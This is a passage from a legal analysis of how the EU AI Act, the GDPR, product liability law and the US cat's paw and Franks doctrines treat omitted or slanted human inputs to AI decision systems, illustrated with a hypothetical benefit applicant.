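Developers' instructions may cover the format of inputs but not whether they are complete. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has a checklist for hiring systems with questions about whether the instructions cover file formats, alphabets, and the difference between text, images and video. Following such instructions could catch a CV in an alphabet the system can't handle, but not a recruiter's summary that leaves out the candidate's best job.

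### When the duty applies

None of this binds the city yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duty for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, the duty now applies from 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use on those dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the city introduced its model in 2026 and never changed it significantly, it could wait until August 2030 to comply. A private bank whose credit-scoring software had the same history might never have the duty.

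The same regulation added Article 26 to the provisions on which the European Commission must write guidelines. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that the Commission's first draft covered only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the obligations would follow. Those later guidelines could settle whether "representative" applies to a person's file.

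Public bodies will also have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment has to describe the process in which they will use the system, so the city could explain there how caseworkers fill the page. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, this duty also starts on 2 December 2027, and the public can comment on the draft questionnaire until 15 January 2027.

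### Logs and explanations

The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But it expressly requires input data in the logs only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, and then only the data that led to a match. A benefit system could meet the minimum logging requirements without saving the caseworker's page, unless a regulator decided the page was necessary for monitoring risks. Even a saved page would show only what the system received.

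Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on an Annex III system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The city would have to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision". It would not have to list documents that nobody used, but if it tells Lind that it counted €900 as income, she will know what to correct. An explanation helps much less when nothing in it points to the omitted fact, such as a medical condition that would have increased her expenses.

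It isn't clear whether Article 86 already applies. The postponement covers the sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set duties for developers and deployers, but not the section containing Article 86, which took effect on 2 August 2026. However, the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027. The special rule for older systems is a further obstacle.

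Once the duty applies, a breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more. Each country decides how far public authorities can be fined. Lind could complain to the supervising authority, but Article 26 doesn't entitle her to compensation.

A directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025 would have helped people claim compensation. A claimant could have established a deployer's fault by proving that the deployer had fed a high-risk system irrelevant data under its control. If that fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did. The provision on inputs mentioned only irrelevant data, so it might not have covered a missing letter.

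### Accuracy and completeness under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to Lind's file. It places most duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. In this case, the controller is the city.

Personal data must be accurate, and the controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they are used for. "Wages of €900" is inaccurate. "Deposit of €900" is true, but Lind could argue that it is inaccurate for this purpose because it is misleading as a measure of her income.

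The GDPR also addresses missing data more directly than the AI Act does. It requires data to be "adequate" for their purpose, and Article 16 lets people have incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own. Lind could therefore ask the city to record that she has to repay the €900. The city would then have a corrected file on which to decide again, though the correction itself wouldn't reverse the refusal.

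The caseworker's opinions are probably also Lind's personal data. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. Lind could dispute the facts behind an opinion, but she isn't entitled to replace every opinion she dislikes.

Someone who suffers damage from a breach can claim compensation, and the controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. In *GP v juris* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a controller can't prove this merely by blaming a person acting under its authority. A city therefore couldn't avoid liability merely by showing that a caseworker ignored its instructions.

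### When producing a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised a European Commission proposal to loosen this restriction.

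*Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, found in March that a draft compromise between national governments appeared to drop the change. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the AI and data halves of the wider package had diverged sharply after the AI half reached a provisional agreement.

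An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having one body calculate a score and another take the formal decision. The CJEU considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score, and OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score.

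SCHUFA argued that it only produced information and that the lender decided. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court's main reason, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, was that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in legal protection. OQ could have asked the lender for an explanation, but the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

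The ruling did not make every score a decision. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role and whether an exception applied. But *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the British law firm Bristows, describes the restriction as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not object.

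### Could a human summary be the decision?

The Court's reasoning seems at first to fit Lind's caseworker. The page is formally only preparation, yet it may determine the result in almost every case. If the law applies only to the final step, it will not cover the person who had the most influence on the result.

But Article 22 also requires the decision to rest solely on automated processing. The law firm TLT notes that SCHUFA's scoring easily met this condition because it was automated profiling. A summary written by a caseworker isn't automated, however strongly the next decision-maker relies on it. The SCHUFA ruling widened the meaning of "decision" but left the "solely" requirement in place, so it can't make a caseworker's summary count as an Article 22 decision.

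The model's score could itself be the decision if the officer signs almost every refusal the model recommends. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) cites a warning that people may "rubber stamp" such results because they lack the time, context or skills to do more. The city would have a weak argument that the process wasn't solely automated because a caseworker wrote the input. People also supplied much of the information behind credit scores, and supplying facts is not the same as considering the result.

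| Who prepares the input | How the decision is made | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | An officer reads the page and decides | No, because nothing is automated |
| Caseworker | A model gives a score, and an officer follows it in almost all cases | Probably, to the score |
| Caseworker | A model gives a score, and an officer properly reconsiders the case | Probably not |
| Language model | An officer relies on its summary in almost all cases | Unsettled |

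These answers are inferences from the ruling. The last row is closest to SCHUFA, because a machine-written summary is automated and can determine the officer's decision. But a summary has no pass mark, so it would be harder to prove that the officer drew strongly on it.

The second row could also become harder to defend as the mediator gains influence. If the caseworker's page ended with "clearly not in hardship" and the model almost always agreed, the city could argue that a person had really made the decision. Lind might then lose Article 22's protection because someone had slanted the input.

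### Product liability

Lind might instead want to sue the developer. The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects, even if they were not at fault. It does not treat information as a product, so the caseworker's page can't be a defective product.

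The directive can apply to a data feed because it covers digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer controls their integration or supply. It gives the example of a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A medical device that relied on a faulty feed of this kind could be defective even if its software processed the data correctly. A caseworker's notes about individual applicants are unlikely to count as such a service.

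Faulty inputs may also expose a defect in the software. Courts have to consider a product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use, which for a medical chatbot includes patients leaving out symptoms. A patient could argue that a safe product would have asked about regular medication before recommending home care, and the developer would reply that no product can ask about everything.

If the chatbot is defective, the directive doesn't allow a court to reduce the developer's liability even if a third party, such as a nurse who omitted an allergy, also contributed to the harm. A court can reduce it if the injured person was at fault, for example by knowingly concealing the allergy. If the chatbot has no defect and the omission alone caused the harm, the developer isn't liable under the directive.

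Lind's claim would fail earlier. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so she couldn't use it to recover the €600.

### The biased supervisor

American law has older doctrines for decision-makers who act on tainted information. One covers *cat's paw* cases, in which a biased supervisor uses an unbiased superior to dismiss an employee. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire, and the cat burns its paw.

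Vincent Staub, the plaintiff in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), was a hospital technician and army reservist. Two supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had broken its terms. The hospital's head of human resources, who did not share their resentment, relied on the report, reviewed his file and dismissed him. Staub said the warning rested on a fabricated accusation, but she didn't check this with the supervisor who had issued it.

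The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if three conditions are met:

1. A supervisor's act was motivated by unlawful bias, in this case hostility to military service.
2. The supervisor intended the act to cause a dismissal or similar harm.
3. The act was a *proximate cause* of that harm, meaning a sufficiently direct one.

An independent investigation doesn't automatically protect the employer. The biased report can still be a cause if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that the dismissal was entirely justified on other grounds.

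The judgment concerned a warning and a report, and didn't set out a separate test for omissions. Suppose an AI system ranks delivery drivers for redundancy, using a one-page review by each driver's manager. One manager, who resents a driver's reserve duty, leaves the driver's five years without an accident out of the review. The system ranks the driver last, and the company dismisses him. The manager acted by submitting a slanted review, so the omission could arguably satisfy the test.

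No published decision appears to have applied *Staub* to an AI decider, so this is an inference. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a prominent lawsuit over AI in hiring, a federal judge let discrimination claims proceed in 2024 on a different theory, that the software company may have acted as the employers' agent.

In the drivers' case, the doctrine would carry over fairly well, because the manager had both the bias and the intention. The employer could hardly call the system's ranking an independent investigation if the system received only the manager's page. A court might find causation easier to examine, since it could order the system to be run again with the accident record included.

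The test's requirement of intent would be harder to meet. Rotterdam's caseworkers didn't know that their comments fed an algorithm, so they might not have intended even a prejudiced comment to cause an investigation. A manager who omits the safety record in haste also falls outside the test. So does the caseworker who refuses Lind to save money, because *Staub* concerns unlawful bias in employment, not every unfair motive.

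### False statements to a judge

The other doctrine concerns police officers who apply for search warrants. An officer gives a judge an *affidavit*, a sworn written statement, and the judge decides whether it shows *probable cause*, meaning a fair probability that a search will find evidence of a crime. The suspect isn't there to correct the affidavit, which puts the judge in much the same position as an AI system that receives only a caseworker's page.

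*Franks v. Delaware* (1978) allows defendants to challenge such an affidavit afterwards. They must first make a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the statement was necessary to the finding of probable cause. If they succeed, they get a hearing, where they must prove the falsehood and the officer's state of mind on the balance of probabilities. The court then deletes the false statement. If what remains doesn't show probable cause, the court voids the warrant and excludes the evidence found with it.

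The Supreme Court dealt only with false statements, but lower courts have extended the test to omissions. They add the missing fact instead of deleting a false one, then ask whether the corrected affidavit would still show probable cause. In *United States v. Colkley* (1990), an affidavit left out that six eyewitnesses had failed to identify the suspect from photographs. The appeals court required proof that the officer meant to mislead the judge or recklessly disregarded the risk of doing so. It upheld the warrant, partly because the affidavit would have shown probable cause even with the missing fact included.

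A court could use the same method on Lind's page. It would delete "wages of €900" if the caseworker had written it, or add the sister's letter if the caseworker had left it out, and then ask whether she qualified. No court appears to have done this for an AI decider in a published decision. Disputes about AI in warrant cases have instead concerned results shown to a human judge, such as a face recognition match. If police relied on a match without revealing that they had searched with a photograph of Woody Harrelson, the omission would be a strong candidate for a *Franks* challenge.

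The test would be harder to apply to an AI decider. A court applying *Franks* decides for itself whether the corrected affidavit is sufficient, and doesn't ask what the first judge would have done. If the decider were an AI system, the court might be tempted to run the corrected page through it again. If the score varied between 0.57 and 0.67 around the fund's threshold of 0.60, the outcome could depend on which run the court used. The court would follow *Franks* more closely by applying the fund's rules directly.

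The requirement to show dishonesty or recklessness also makes more sense for warrants than for benefits. Courts are reluctant to discard reliable evidence of a crime just because an officer made an innocent mistake, but there is no similar reason to withhold €600 from someone who qualifies for it.

### Proof and access to the missing facts

The person affected often has the least information about the omission, so a rule that makes them prove it can be hard to use.

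| Rule | Who has to prove what | How the person might discover an omission |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(4) | The authority has to establish a breach | By complaining to the authority, or from an explanation under Article 86 |
| GDPR accuracy | The controller has to show compliance, but a person seeking compensation has to prove damage and its cause | By requesting their personal data |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The controller has to show that its use of automated decisions was lawful | By asking how the system used their data |
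| Product Liability Directive | The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, though courts can presume some of this | Through a court order, once the claim is plausible |
| Cat's paw | The employee has to prove the bias, intention and cause; under the law in *Staub*, the employer can then prove it would have acted anyway | Through documents and sworn testimony obtained before trial |
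| *Franks* | The defendant has to make a substantial showing before getting a hearing, then prove the case there | From the affidavit and other evidence, often without questioning the officer first |

For Lind, the GDPR's right of access is probably the most useful of these. She can request a free copy of her personal data, and the city normally has a month to respond. If it sends her both the caseworker's page and the information in the letter, she can compare them without having to prove wrongdoing. The city may have to withhold details that would harm her sister's privacy, but that would hardly justify withholding the fact that Lind owes €900.

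If Article 22 applies, Lind can also ask how the system used her data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. It suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result might help. The city could tell Lind that it would have paid her if the €900 had not counted as income, which would show her that the letter mattered even if the explanation never mentioned it.

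These rights are less useful if the city didn't save the page or if the logs are gone by the time she asks. If her sister explained the loan by telephone and nobody made a note, Lind would have to rely on their own evidence about the call.
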